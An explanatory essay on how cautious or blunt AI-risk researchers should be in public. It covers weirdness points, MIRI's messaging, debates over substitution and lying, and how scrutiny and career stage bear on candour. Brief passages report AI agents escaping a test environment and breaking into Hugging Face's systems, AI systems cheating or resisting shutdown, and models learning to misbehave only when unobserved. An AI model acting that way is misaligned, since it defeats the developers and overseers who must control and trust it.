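# How careful should people working on AI risk be in public? The arguments and the evidence

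## What caution in public statements means, and how the dispute began

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could end human life. They disagree about how to say so in public. One camp advises measured claims, familiar topics and wording that colleagues have checked, so that officials and journalists keep listening. The other holds that such care hides the message and makes people trust the speaker less. The dispute is about communication caution, which is the care a person takes in deciding which claims to make in public, how confidently and in what tone to make them, and what review to get first.

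Suppose a researcher who believes that AI may well kill everyone gets ten minutes with a state legislator. She could say "The systems these companies are trying to build could kill everyone," "There is a serious but uncertain risk from advanced AI," or "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon." She can believe all three, so none would be a lie. But a legislator who hears only about terrorists will probably think about screening what chatbots tell people about pathogens, which doesn't address the risk of a system escaping its developers' control. If he hears only of a serious but uncertain risk, he may fund a study. Only the first statement gives him a reason to ask whether anyone should build such systems at all.

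That sentence is a blunt statement, one that gives the speaker's main worry rather than a milder one. "Serious but uncertain" is hedging, wording that signals uncertainty or limits a claim, and here it also leaves out what the danger is. The remark about terrorists is substitution, because she argues from a concern she thinks more acceptable than the one that moves her. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, describes a real case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official turned out to be already worried about AI wiping out humanity. Soares tells the story as an advocate and does not name the official.

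Whether a statement is blunt depends on what the speaker believes. A biosecurity expert who worries most about terrorism is being blunt when they say so. Someone who says "I put the chance of extinction at one in ten" is being blunt if that is their estimate, but understating their view if they tell friends it is nine in ten. Outsiders have to guess what the speaker believes, so they can seldom check a charge of cowardice or exaggeration.

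### Five things that people call caution

"Be careful what you say" could ask at least five different things of the researcher in the legislator's office.

| Kind of caution | What she does |
|---|---|
| Choice of claim | Talks about terrorism and leaves extinction out |
| Stated confidence | Says that AI "may pose risks", whatever probability she holds |
| Tone | Stays calm and courteous, whatever she claims |
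| Prior review | Shows her remarks to her employer first and drops what the employer strikes out |
| Silence | Turns down the meeting, or goes and talks about something else |

A person can be careful in one of these ways and careless in another. She can say gently that everyone may die, or speak loudly and angrily about students using chatbots for homework. A press office may approve a blunt sentence, and an unsupervised researcher may still write a timid one.

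Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing what people say with how they say it. Soares charges many people who understand the danger with cowardice. In a footnote to the post, he explains that he means the content and not the tone or demeanour, and he grants that arrogance and overconfidence annoy listeners and can cause a backlash. A hurried reader could miss this and take the post as a call to shout, but a colleague who asks researchers to sound less arrogant doesn't disagree with him on that point. He does blur the distinction himself by opening the same post with advice about manner, because he thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's shame and treat the worry as shameful.

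The advice that MIRI's staff received similarly mixed tone with the choice of claim. According to MIRI (2024), several people told its communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay well within the Overton window (the range of political positions people can voice without being dismissed as extreme), and not to lose credibility by being weird. Diplomacy is mostly a matter of tone, while the Overton window concerns the choice of claim. MIRI's main reply was about the claim. Its staff believe that only the full message will move governments to take measures as drastic as the ones they want. One could accept that reply and still think that a diplomatic manner would help.

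For people inside AI companies, caution often means having their statements reviewed beforehand, or fearing the consequences if they skip that review. In a June 2024 open letter, former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke up about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Telling people inside these companies to be braver or to hedge more only partly addresses their situation, because someone else can veto their statements.

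Silence is the hardest kind of caution to study because it leaves no text that researchers could show to an audience. MIRI's staff wrote in 2024 that many people who had long known about the danger had kept quiet or talked only to other insiders, and asked them to start by talking to friends and family.

### Who speaks about AI risk

AI risk covers several dangers. One is misuse, such as a criminal using AI to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. The danger that divides people most is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The worry is that developers will build systems that are more capable than people and have goals the developers did not intend, a failure that researchers call misalignment. David Krueger argued in *Facing AI extinction*, a magazine comment of April 2023, that AI systems could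 deprive humans of resources just as humans used their intelligence to outcompete other species, many of which died out. He answered the objection that people would stay in charge of their tools by saying that many people might deploy a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them enormously rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone. He added that no safe experiment can settle whether a given system would escape in this way. People who speak honestly about the risk therefore have to rely on judgement rather than test results, which is one reason why stated confidence is so contentious.

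The people who voice these worries have different things to lose. Academics such as Krueger depend on the respect of their peers, and by his account many AI researchers were quick to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Company staff see the newest systems first, but their employers can discipline them for what they say. Company heads, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, get the most attention, and they sell the technology they warn about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that his company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they regulate.

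Advocacy groups such as MIRI and the Midas Project, a watchdog, exist to speak publicly, so they can hardly stay silent. Funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which support many of the non-profits, speak in public less often, but a grantee's reputation can affect their own.

That last effect is an example of spillover, in which one person's statement affects how audiences receive their colleagues, their employer or the whole field. Matthew Barnett and two co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They therefore took up the book by the community's best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and his co-author Soares as the closest thing to one. Safety researchers who reject Yudkowsky's conclusions may still have to answer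 for them.

### From 2014 to 2026

The early advice came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In November 2014, Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* argued that people take someone with many strange opinions less seriously, so a reformer should pick a few and otherwise look conventional. His list of strange causes included work on AI risk, along with open borders and cryonics. He suggested that the movement might leave the topic to MIRI and not talk about it much elsewhere. His advice was about which claims to make and, for some people, about staying silent, and had little to do with hedging. He offered it tentatively and warned that the evidence for it was not very strong.

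The subject became public in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The copy at Longterm Wiki raises propaganda first, then lost jobs, and then nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. A reader could sign it for any of those reasons. At about the same time, a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. Krueger recounted that she could not suppress her laughter. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* includes a collection of headlines, among them the New York Times report on that statement and a TIME piece titled "Pausing AI Developments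 Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

In May 2024, MIRI declared a strategy of blunt public messaging, aimed at a worldwide shutdown of frontier development (work on the most capable systems). Soares published his call for courage in June 2025, and he and Yudkowsky published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that September.

AI companies changed their public positions quickly during 2026. In January Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still recommended limited rules while evidence for stronger ones came in, and called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable. On 4 June Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments should set the rules and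 that no single lab or company should decide the pace. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including Amodei's. The signers asked the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement's language as careful and slightly vague. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signers were blunter in their own words.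 Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

Lawmakers were using similar language by early September. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Altman agreed, Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Hassabis spoke of the right path forward.

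### What changed, and for whom

In 2014 the practical question was whether people could mention AI risk at all without losing trust in themselves or in others linked to them. That question remains, but it is narrower. A researcher visiting a legislator's office can now cite the chief executives of AI companies, and the legislator may have signed a warning too.

Company heads' statements are now milder than those of MIRI's staff, though. These executives had already signed a statement using the word "extinction" in 2023. The remedy they propose is new, and Amodei is explicit that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. The near-term disaster he describes in most detail is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet within six to twelve months and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a grave prediction, but far less severe than everyone dying. Readers can't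 tell from the essay whether it is what worries him most or the version he thinks people will accept. Wildeford, by now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. Calling for a worldwide shutdown could still do a speaker considerable harm.

The risk of speaking publicly also seems to vary with rank. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list on 28 July. It held 1,134 signatures, and 267 of those people, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names. Some may just value privacy, but Amodei's signature doesn't show that a junior engineer can sign without risk.

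The shift of 2026 also does not show that blunt campaigning worked. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the speed at which AI now helps to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He maintains that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the systems were too weak to learn much from. Either years of blunt warnings or years of patient, cautious work inside the companies may have prepared him and others to interpret the summer's events as they did, and the sequence of events is consistent with both explanations.

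The shift also means that older evidence about how people react to extinction warnings may be out of date. In the spring of 2023, these warnings came from people whom a White House spokeswoman could laugh off. Listeners today may well have heard something similar from the head of OpenAI, so they may react differently.

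## The arguments for caution and for bluntness

Most arguments about how to talk about AI risk are predictions that people will stop listening, take away the wrong idea, feel deceived, or finally pay attention. The argument from honesty is different because its supporters would still hold it even if blunt statements persuaded nobody.

### Three reasons for care

Wildeford's 2014 idea of weirdness points rests on three premises. People take an opinion less seriously when it sounds strange. A strange opinion also makes everything else about the speaker seem strange, which psychologists call a halo effect. And an audience will tolerate only so much strangeness, so each odd view leaves less tolerance for the others. Wildeford therefore told reformers to ration their odd views and otherwise look conventional. His example is someone who urges all their friends to give half their income to MIRI,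 become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders. He guessed that this person would do better by picking one. *Weirdness points* calls the same thing an "idiosyncrasy budget" and links it to the economist Robin Hanson's advice that contrarians should pick a few battles and conform elsewhere.

This advice limits how many odd views a person pushes, but they can still state the one they choose plainly. A researcher follows it if they wear a suit, have conventional opinions about tax and diet, and tell a legislator that AI may kill everyone. Wildeford came closer to recommending substitution when he suggested campaigning for ordinary policies that are almost as good as the odd one. A supporter of universal basic income, for example, could ask for a better tax credit for low earners. With AI, people disagree about whether any ordinary policy is almost as good.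 Wildeford also recommended two persuasion techniques, which for AI would lead to opposite first requests. One is to start with a small request and build up, which would mean first asking companies for safety reports. The other is to start with a huge request in order to settle for less, which would mean first asking for a worldwide shutdown.

Critics of the idea doubt that listeners' tolerance simply runs down with each odd view. *The economy of weirdness* considers views that make some people like the speaker more and others less. If each of three such views drives away half of the people who hear it, twelve or thirteen of a hundred listeners stay when reactions to the views are unrelated, but fifty stay when the people who like the first view also like the other two. For example, a campaigner against the minimum wage loses little support by also backing other free-market policies. A call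 to halt AI development probably works in the same way, since anyone who accepts that AI could kill everyone is already likely to consider a halt. Endorsing cryonics as well would drive away more listeners.

The budget may also depend on who is listening. *Can you gain weirdness points* suggests that a person's community could matter more than anything the person does. None of these writers measured how listeners react, and Wildeford asked for market research on how odd each belief seems.

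Another reason for care is that ideas change as people pass them on. Listeners remember the easy part of a message, which in a warning about AI is that AI will be very powerful. It is harder to explain why its builders might lose control of it. Someone who takes in only the easy part has a reason to build AI faster, so a warning that loses the harder part in retelling could speed up the race to build AI instead of slowing it.

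In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes how a warning about AI can backfire. In his story, you tell a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it too quickly would be dangerous. The friend grasps only the first point and tries to make sure that people they like build it first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen more than once, though he gives no examples. He worries most about governments, especially national security officials, because he thinks they care more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that all countries share.

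Soares gives his own example in the post that MIRI published. US Vice-President J. D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. An interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was discussing the real danger at all. Both reactions are reasonable, because Vance took the possibility seriously but immediately turned to competition with China.

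Karnofsky still doesn't recommend silence. He dislikes slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!", partly because they may only make people associate the idea with being annoying, but he also dislikes vague claims that AI could harm society and messages that dwell on whichever risks are easiest to understand. He wants listeners to understand enough to defend a sensible position in a long conversation. One of the points he most wants them to learn is that AI could turn against the people who build it, because that removes the reason to build it first. A legislator who has heard only about terrorists using AI could easily decide that his own country needs the best AI soonest. Karnofsky's argument therefore counts against replacing this risk with ones that are easier to understand, as well as against slogans.

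A defender of bluntness can answer that a short message can also make the point that it won't help if the right country builds powerful AI first, as the word "anyone" does in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Karnofsky was also writing in January 2023, when a warning might have been the first thing to draw an official's attention to powerful AI. Companies have since advertised their systems to everybody, so keeping quiet about the danger no longer keeps officials from seeing what they could gain from the technology.

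The third worry is false alarms. Audiences judge speakers by their earlier warnings, and a warning looks mistaken if nothing has happened yet, even if the danger was real. People who raise the alarm early may have lost their listeners' trust by the time they need it most. This risk is especially high for predictions of extinction, which can't build trust by coming true because nobody would survive.

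This judgement can be unfair. Suppose a speaker correctly says that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so five quiet years are the likelier outcome even though the speaker is right. Suppose also that a listener at first thinks it equally likely that the speaker is right and that there is no risk at all. After five quiet years, the listener should lower the chance that the speaker is right from 50 per cent to 37 per cent (0.59 divided by 1.59). A real audience may instead dismiss the claim altogether.

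| Yearly risk the speaker claims | Chance of five quiet years if the claim is right | Belief in the claim after five quiet years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 30% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Years without a catastrophe should damage the credibility of bold claims much more than that of moderate ones. Someone who claimed a yearly risk of 50 per cent would deserve to lose almost all credibility after five such years, whereas someone who claimed 1 per cent would lose next to none. This is a good reason to be careful with numbers and dates, but little reason to avoid the word "extinction". The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Most people who give these warnings expect the risk to grow as systems improve, which would make the early years even weaker evidence against them.

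Speakers can protect themselves by saying in advance what they expect and when. The book's title is a conditional, so it isn't tested until someone builds what it warns about. Until then the audience has nothing to check, so a speaker who wants to be believed has to add predictions that could come true before any catastrophe. Someone who had predicted that AI agents would break out of their test environments could have pointed to OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure.

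Mild warnings can also reduce trust later. In the comments under his post, Soares wrote that members of Congress may be exasperated if advocates talk to them only about bioweapons, then come back a year later to say that everyone is on track to die. Karnofsky fears that companies might train their systems until worrying incidents became rare, and that people with a shallow idea of the danger would then relax, although the systems might only have learned to misbehave when nobody could catch them.

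### Four reasons for bluntness

The first argument, from Soares, is that listeners copy a speaker's shame or conviction. He thinks listeners are more likely to treat extinction as a serious danger if speakers do, and that speakers should therefore stop apologising for the belief. In the post, he adds that they can speak with authority because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field say the problem is real. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that these experts don't.

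A commenter under MIRI's post agreed with its point about shame but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots or is an ideologue, and they won't feel free to ask why anyone would believe it. The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that speakers should pay attention to what the other person already thinks, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend that something was obvious.

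His appeal to experts also drew the objection that other experts disagree and many people can spot cherry-picking. Another reader replied that almost no respected doctors worry about witches' curses and almost all climate scientists worry about carbon dioxide, while the share of AI researchers who fear a catastrophe is somewhere in between. If those researchers are wrong, the reader argued, they are making the kind of mistake that good experts make.

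The next argument is that substitution sounds evasive. A speaker's reasons for thinking an issue is secondary tend to show as gaps in their case for it. Listeners who notice the gaps will decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and will not want them as an ally or a source of information. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, says that this approach has already backfired several times. He thinks, for instance, that because California's bill SB 1047 asked for so little, politicians took it for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors. In the comments he compared the usual policy language to saying "gravity risks" in a car hurtling towards a cliff, when the thing to say is "stop". He also complained that the word "risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday.

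But plenty of people in Washington who talk about bioweapons are sincerely worried about them, and for them it isn't substitution. Soares answered by imagining that the whole world already agreed that the race was suicidal. He bet that the same people would then no longer want to deal with bioweapons first and the race later. It's useful for speakers to ask themselves what they would want in that case, though nobody else can check the answer.

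He also has little evidence that audiences notice. The official in his dinner story told the other guests that his worries were much bigger than theirs but did not accuse them of hiding anything, which suggests that he thought they had underrated the danger.

Soares's third argument is that talking about other AI problems wastes officials' limited attention, because the remedies for deepfakes, job losses or bioterrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. There may also be too little time to start with familiar problems and work up to superintelligence over many years, so he thinks speakers should begin with it. He writes that he has watched friends promote the bioterrorism worry for years and that, as far as he can tell, it has produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He grants that the problems overlap a little.

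His critics think they overlap more than that. A law that makes companies test whether their models help with pathogens also creates inspectors and legal powers that a government could later use against other dangers. One commenter thought SB 1047 would have helped reduce the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from enough.

The choice also depends on how likely each request is to succeed. Suppose a legislator would act on a mild request half the time and on a blunt one only one time in twenty. The blunt request is then worth making only if the measure it asks for would do at least ten times as much good. Soares thinks mild measures do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so in his view the blunt request easily meets that standard. Someone who thinks mild measures help a fair amount will prefer the mild request.

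Leahy and Alfour (2023) made the argument from honesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published that October. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI company in London, were attacking a line of reasoning they kept hearing from people in AI safety. These people thought it would be great to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), but that this was infeasible and anyone who called for it would lose influence over what was feasible. They would therefore be tactical about what they said, without lying outright.

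Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the motive, and that lying about grave matters is wrong. They concluded that anyone who thinks a saner world would already have stopped must say so publicly, even if the speaker expects honesty to raise the chance of doom.

Leahy and Alfour also had a practical complaint, that many safety researchers loudly praised AI companies' new responsible scaling policies but kept quiet about wanting a halt. These policies are promises to match a company's safeguards to what its models can do. When Leahy and Alfour asked for a halt, they said, people told them that most of the field disagreed. They told people who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public, that those people were setting the range themselves.

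Many readers rejected the definition. Daniel Filan takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it in short conversations. People presumably assume he doesn't take them, but he didn't consider this lying. When Leahy and Alfour posted the essay on a second forum, a commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour can honestly campaign for 15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for 20.

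One of the two essayists later narrowed the claim in *On Lies and Liars*, which defines lying as telling people things that predictably make them more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The writer thought lying was sometimes justified, for example when a murderer asks where your friend is or when strangers pry into your private life, but wanted extremely high standards when the subject is human extinction. The murderer example is a problem for the original essay, because a researcher who thinks candour will get people killed could claim the same excuse. The writer's defence is that it is very hard to do better than rules against misrepresenting your beliefs, and much easier to feel cleverer than the rule than to actually be cleverer.

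Other readers said that Leahy and Alfour had misdescribed what people believe. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the essay accuses of "the loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often says that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually adds that this looks costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that many of the people the essay attacks think measures short of a pause could bring the risk of disaster below 10 per cent. He also thought that pausing only the training of larger models might not help much, and that a useful pause would have to cover chip production too. A researcher who said only "we should stop" would leave it unclear which kind of pause they meant.

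A commenter called evhub thought that people should be open about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but he did not think they should all call for a pause. He would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but he doubted that a generic pause would make good policy. He thought that scientists helped when they said publicly that climate change was a real danger, but that pressuring them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it did a lot of harm. On this view, a person can be completely blunt about the danger and still argue for modest measures.

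Eli Tyre agreed with most of the essay but disagreed about what counts as lying. He had interviewed a number of people in or near AI policy, and thought that many of them said things they believed while leaving out beliefs that sounded too extreme. He would call this lying only if someone asked them directly about the risk of an AI takeover and they implied that it was lower than they privately thought. That rule was hard to apply to a case the commenters discussed, in which a witness at a US Senate hearing answered "I don't know" to a question about apocalyptic risks. One commenter at first thought the senator had been asking about timing, but later mostly agreed that the witness had deliberately avoided discussing the risk. Tyre was unsure whether to call the answer a lie, and another commenter called it hiding rather than lying.

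### The exchange under Soares's post

Several of the people who challenged Soares in 2025 share his worry about extinction. One of them, in a comment under MIRI's post, agreed about not sounding ashamed but didn't believe the claim in the book's title. The commenter wrote that speakers should work out which position they do have the courage to state, and then state it as sensible. That position might be that there is a real way AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. The commenter offered this as advice for people who had already decided to speak, and was not convinced that people always should.

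Another reader worried that a modest version would sound like what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the argument that people should act on a tiny chance because the consequences would be enormous. People hear this argument constantly and have learned to ignore it. Soares replied that almost nobody who has studied AI risk thinks the chance is small, though other readers named exceptions, with estimates of around 1 per cent. Soares thought that people who believe the danger is substantial and still say "even if the chance is very small" were doing a lot of damage.

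He then gave examples of statements he would and wouldn't call courageous. He approved of "this is your most likely cause of death" from someone who believes it, and of a company head saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is building it anyway because he would do it better than the next person. Soares wrote that this statement isn't cowardly, even if the action might be. He rejected "we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists made bioweapons" from someone who is mainly worried about superintelligence. His test was whether the speaker has named the central problem and said how bad they think it is. A person with moderate views can pass it, so on this point Soares and his critic disagree about how large the danger is, but hardly at all about how to speak.

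They did disagree about why speakers fail the test. Soares blamed arguments within the community. Researchers who have spent years debating whether the risk is 25 per cent or over 90 per cent think of themselves as uncertain, he argued, so when an official asks how bad things look, they convey only the uncertainty and forget to say that both camps find the race reckless. His critic found this implausible and thought a much bigger obstacle to the message was that so many safety researchers work for AI companies.

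In the same exchange, the critic thought that officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had improved, and that courage had little to do with it. Soares agreed that the conversation changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caught Washington's attention. But he said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before DeepSeek's release. He also thought that reports of AI systems cheating or resisting shutdown had influenced officials at least as much as general progress had, and that blunt people had done much of the work of bringing those reports to officials.

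Neither of them could point to a comparable group of officials who saw the same progress in AI but never met a blunt advocate, so their memories can't settle the question. Another commenter, who had worked on a report in 2023, recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI", and thought that pushing harder would have backfired then but no longer would in 2025. Soares's friend, who helped to draft SB 1047, similarly said that courage that works in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

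The third objection, about honesty, came from a participant who puts the risk nearer to 25 per cent. At that level, they wrote, there are many possible futures in which a movement to stop AI makes things much worse, so they could not honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what they wanted from such a movement. They drew a loose comparison with the Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end. The leftists were right in a sense, but the regime could end in very different ways, and it was a mistake to campaign as though it didn't matter how it ended.

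A reader replied that people with this worry tend not to mention that they wish AI development would stop and find the situation unacceptable. They fear a badly designed halt, but outsiders hear them say that stopping is naive and that carrying on with some safeguards is best. The participant admitted to having done this, and now tries to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". A legislator would learn more from a researcher who told him that she would like development to stop, why she fears some ways of stopping it, and which measure she wants him to support.

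Some readers wanted Soares to go further and condemn the people who build advanced AI. One argued that campaigners against slavery and landmines had succeeded by making those practices shameful, and that anyone who fears extinction but won't call AI developers evil looks insincere. Others were willing to say that the companies were probably committing an atrocity, but not that everyone who works there is evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that radicals often damage their own causes. In his post, Soares had asked speakers to name the danger plainly but had given no advice about blame.

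### Where the disagreement comes from

Whether people favour caution or bluntness depends less on how high they think the risk is than on whether they think mild measures would work. A high estimate can just as well be a reason for tact, because someone who thinks extinction is 90 per cent likely has the most to lose from a message that fails. Greenblatt wrote in 2023 that the risk could fall below 5 per cent if regulators required well-designed scaling policies. If he is right, people who campaign for such policies are asking for what they need. Soares thinks only stopping the race would be enough, so the same campaign looks to him like a distraction.

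The risk of waiting is easier to quantify. Suppose it takes ten years to lead officials from familiar problems to the idea of extinction. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 10 per cent a year, there is a 65 per cent chance that it happens within those ten years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is just under 10 per cent, and the gradual approach looks sensible.

These writers also have different audiences in mind. Karnofsky is thinking of friends and regular readers, who hear from the same person often enough to learn the details. Soares is usually describing private conversations with elected officials, and Wildeford was writing for activists whose friends already found them a bit odd. Leahy and Alfour are thinking of politicians who ask what the rest of the field believes. Each could be right about their own audience, but a remark made to one audience can reach the others within the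 hour. A speaker's duties also depend on who they are.

The dispute is partly about how politics works. Some people think laws come from patient work by people whom officials trust, and that each modest success makes the next one easier. On that view, a statement that makes an adviser lose access to officials does lasting harm. Others think governments act once enough people know that others share their fear, so a proposal can be useful even if it fails. Soares recalls telling the drafters of SB 1047 that an openly extinction-focused bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admits that hindsight may have affected his memory.

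Finally, people disagree about whether honesty is a limit on what speakers may do or one good to weigh against others. Soares says people often accuse him of dodging a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, and he usually answers that the two go together. An experiment in which blunt warnings backfired would therefore damage his case. It would not change the minds of Leahy and Alfour, who accept that speakers may suffer for being honest. People who treat honesty as one good among several would have to weigh the result against the trust they could lose if a legislator later found out what they had been telling their friends.

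## How scrutiny, career stage and role should change the care taken

Suppose a graduate student and the head of an AI company both post "I think this technology may kill everyone." Perhaps forty people read the student's post, and one of them may be deciding whether to hire her. Newspapers cover the executive's post within hours, and reporters ask his staff and investors whether they agree.

More people watch the executive than the other speaker, he is further on in his career, and audiences take what he says as his company's view. These don't always go together. For example, a junior press officer speaks for an institution early in their career, and a retired professor can be famous without representing anyone else.

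### Scrutiny

The more people follow a speaker, the more likely it is that someone will quote a sentence out of context. Karnofsky changed his mind about public writing as his audience grew. In a 2007 blog post, he criticized the "mind-blowing arrogance" of large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential. By 2016 he was running a large funder himself. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), he reported that two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many colleagues. He worried that some readers would think the funder alarmist and hostile to technology, and others would think it overconfident and obsessed with technology.

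The following year, in *Some thoughts on public discourse*, he wrote that many people look for things to quote in bad faith, and many others never correct the first impression they get from those quotes. He acknowledged a less flattering explanation for his change of mind, that outsiders want institutions to publish everything while insiders already have the information they need, but he thought it accounted for only some of the change, not most of it. He also thought publishing had been good for the funder's reputation overall, so his experience supports careful writing more than silence.

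Scrutiny is a better reason to change how a claim is worded than to change the claim itself. If a speaker says "AI may kill everyone" and adds a page of caveats, hostile readers will quote the claim without the caveats. "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone" is just as blunt, but it is harder to quote without the uncertainty. Hedged statements can also be quoted selectively. An opponent of regulation can quote only the second half of "the risk is serious, but nobody knows how large it is."

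Scrutiny also extends to what the speaker said years ago about other subjects. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer*, by a former physicist at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, warns that opponents will search hours of podcast transcripts for a slip. The writer advises people who speak publicly about AI risk to keep their other political opinions to themselves, and perhaps to delete old posts. In the post's running example, a safety advocate tweets strong views about an imaginary political scandal. Followers who disagree stop listening, and the AI industry can then tell politicians on their side that safety advocates all hold the opposing view.

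This is a stricter version of Wildeford's advice to ration odd opinions, and it still allows complete bluntness about AI. The writer wants Steve to warn about extinction without mentioning worms. A related rule of thumb is to avoid arguments that other people couldn't repeat, because a case that persuades only one party's supporters can't spread beyond them.

One sceptical commenter called the advice folk wisdom from a profession that has lost much of its influence, and argued that people are very good at guessing an expert's politics anyway. Another suggested that the cause would be safe if it had visible advocates in both parties. The writer answered that most speakers will be the first informed person their listener has heard on the subject, so the listener won't be comparing several speakers. A third commenter defended the campaign by pointing out that more than 100 British politicians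 had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. That suggests blunt claims can win over politicians, but it doesn't show that silence about other subjects helped.

Scrutiny depends on the setting as well as the speaker. A researcher who explains AI risk on Czech television can be fairly sure that a clumsy phrase won't reach Washington, so such an interview is good practice. An interview with a large American outlet is riskier, partly because journalists may want a particular kind of quotation. A commenter under *Keep Making AI Safety News* objected to advice to worry much less about wording. The commenter thought the media push speakers to attack the AI companies or endorse extreme versions of their own position, and that speakers must make an effort to avoid saying something they will regret or never believed.

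### Career stage

A person early in their career usually has more to lose from a bad impression, because others have little else to judge them by. If a professor with thirty years of published work says something foolish on a podcast, colleagues can weigh the remark against that work. A student's foolish remark may be the only thing a prospective employer knows about her. She may also need a reference from someone who dislikes what she said, and she probably has less money to live on if a job offer falls through.

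But fewer people notice what she says, so she can do less harm to others. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that the more influence people have, the more it matters if they are wrong. *New article* (2018), the organisation's announcement of that advice, gives an exception to the idea that beginners can do little harm, which is that the first people in a neglected field have an unusually large effect on its reputation and on whether others join. A student who gave a wild interview about AI risk in 2014 might have been the only safety researcher the reporter ever met. More than a thousand AI workers have now signed a public statement on the subject, so a single student can do little to define the field.

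The right amount of care also depends on the career a person wants. Someone who hopes to work for a member of Congress will need the trust of people who may not share her views, and the member will have to answer for her old posts. An advocacy group may hire her because of the same posts. An employee at an AI company may do more good by arguing with colleagues who know her work than by posting to strangers, at least until she has some standing outside the company.

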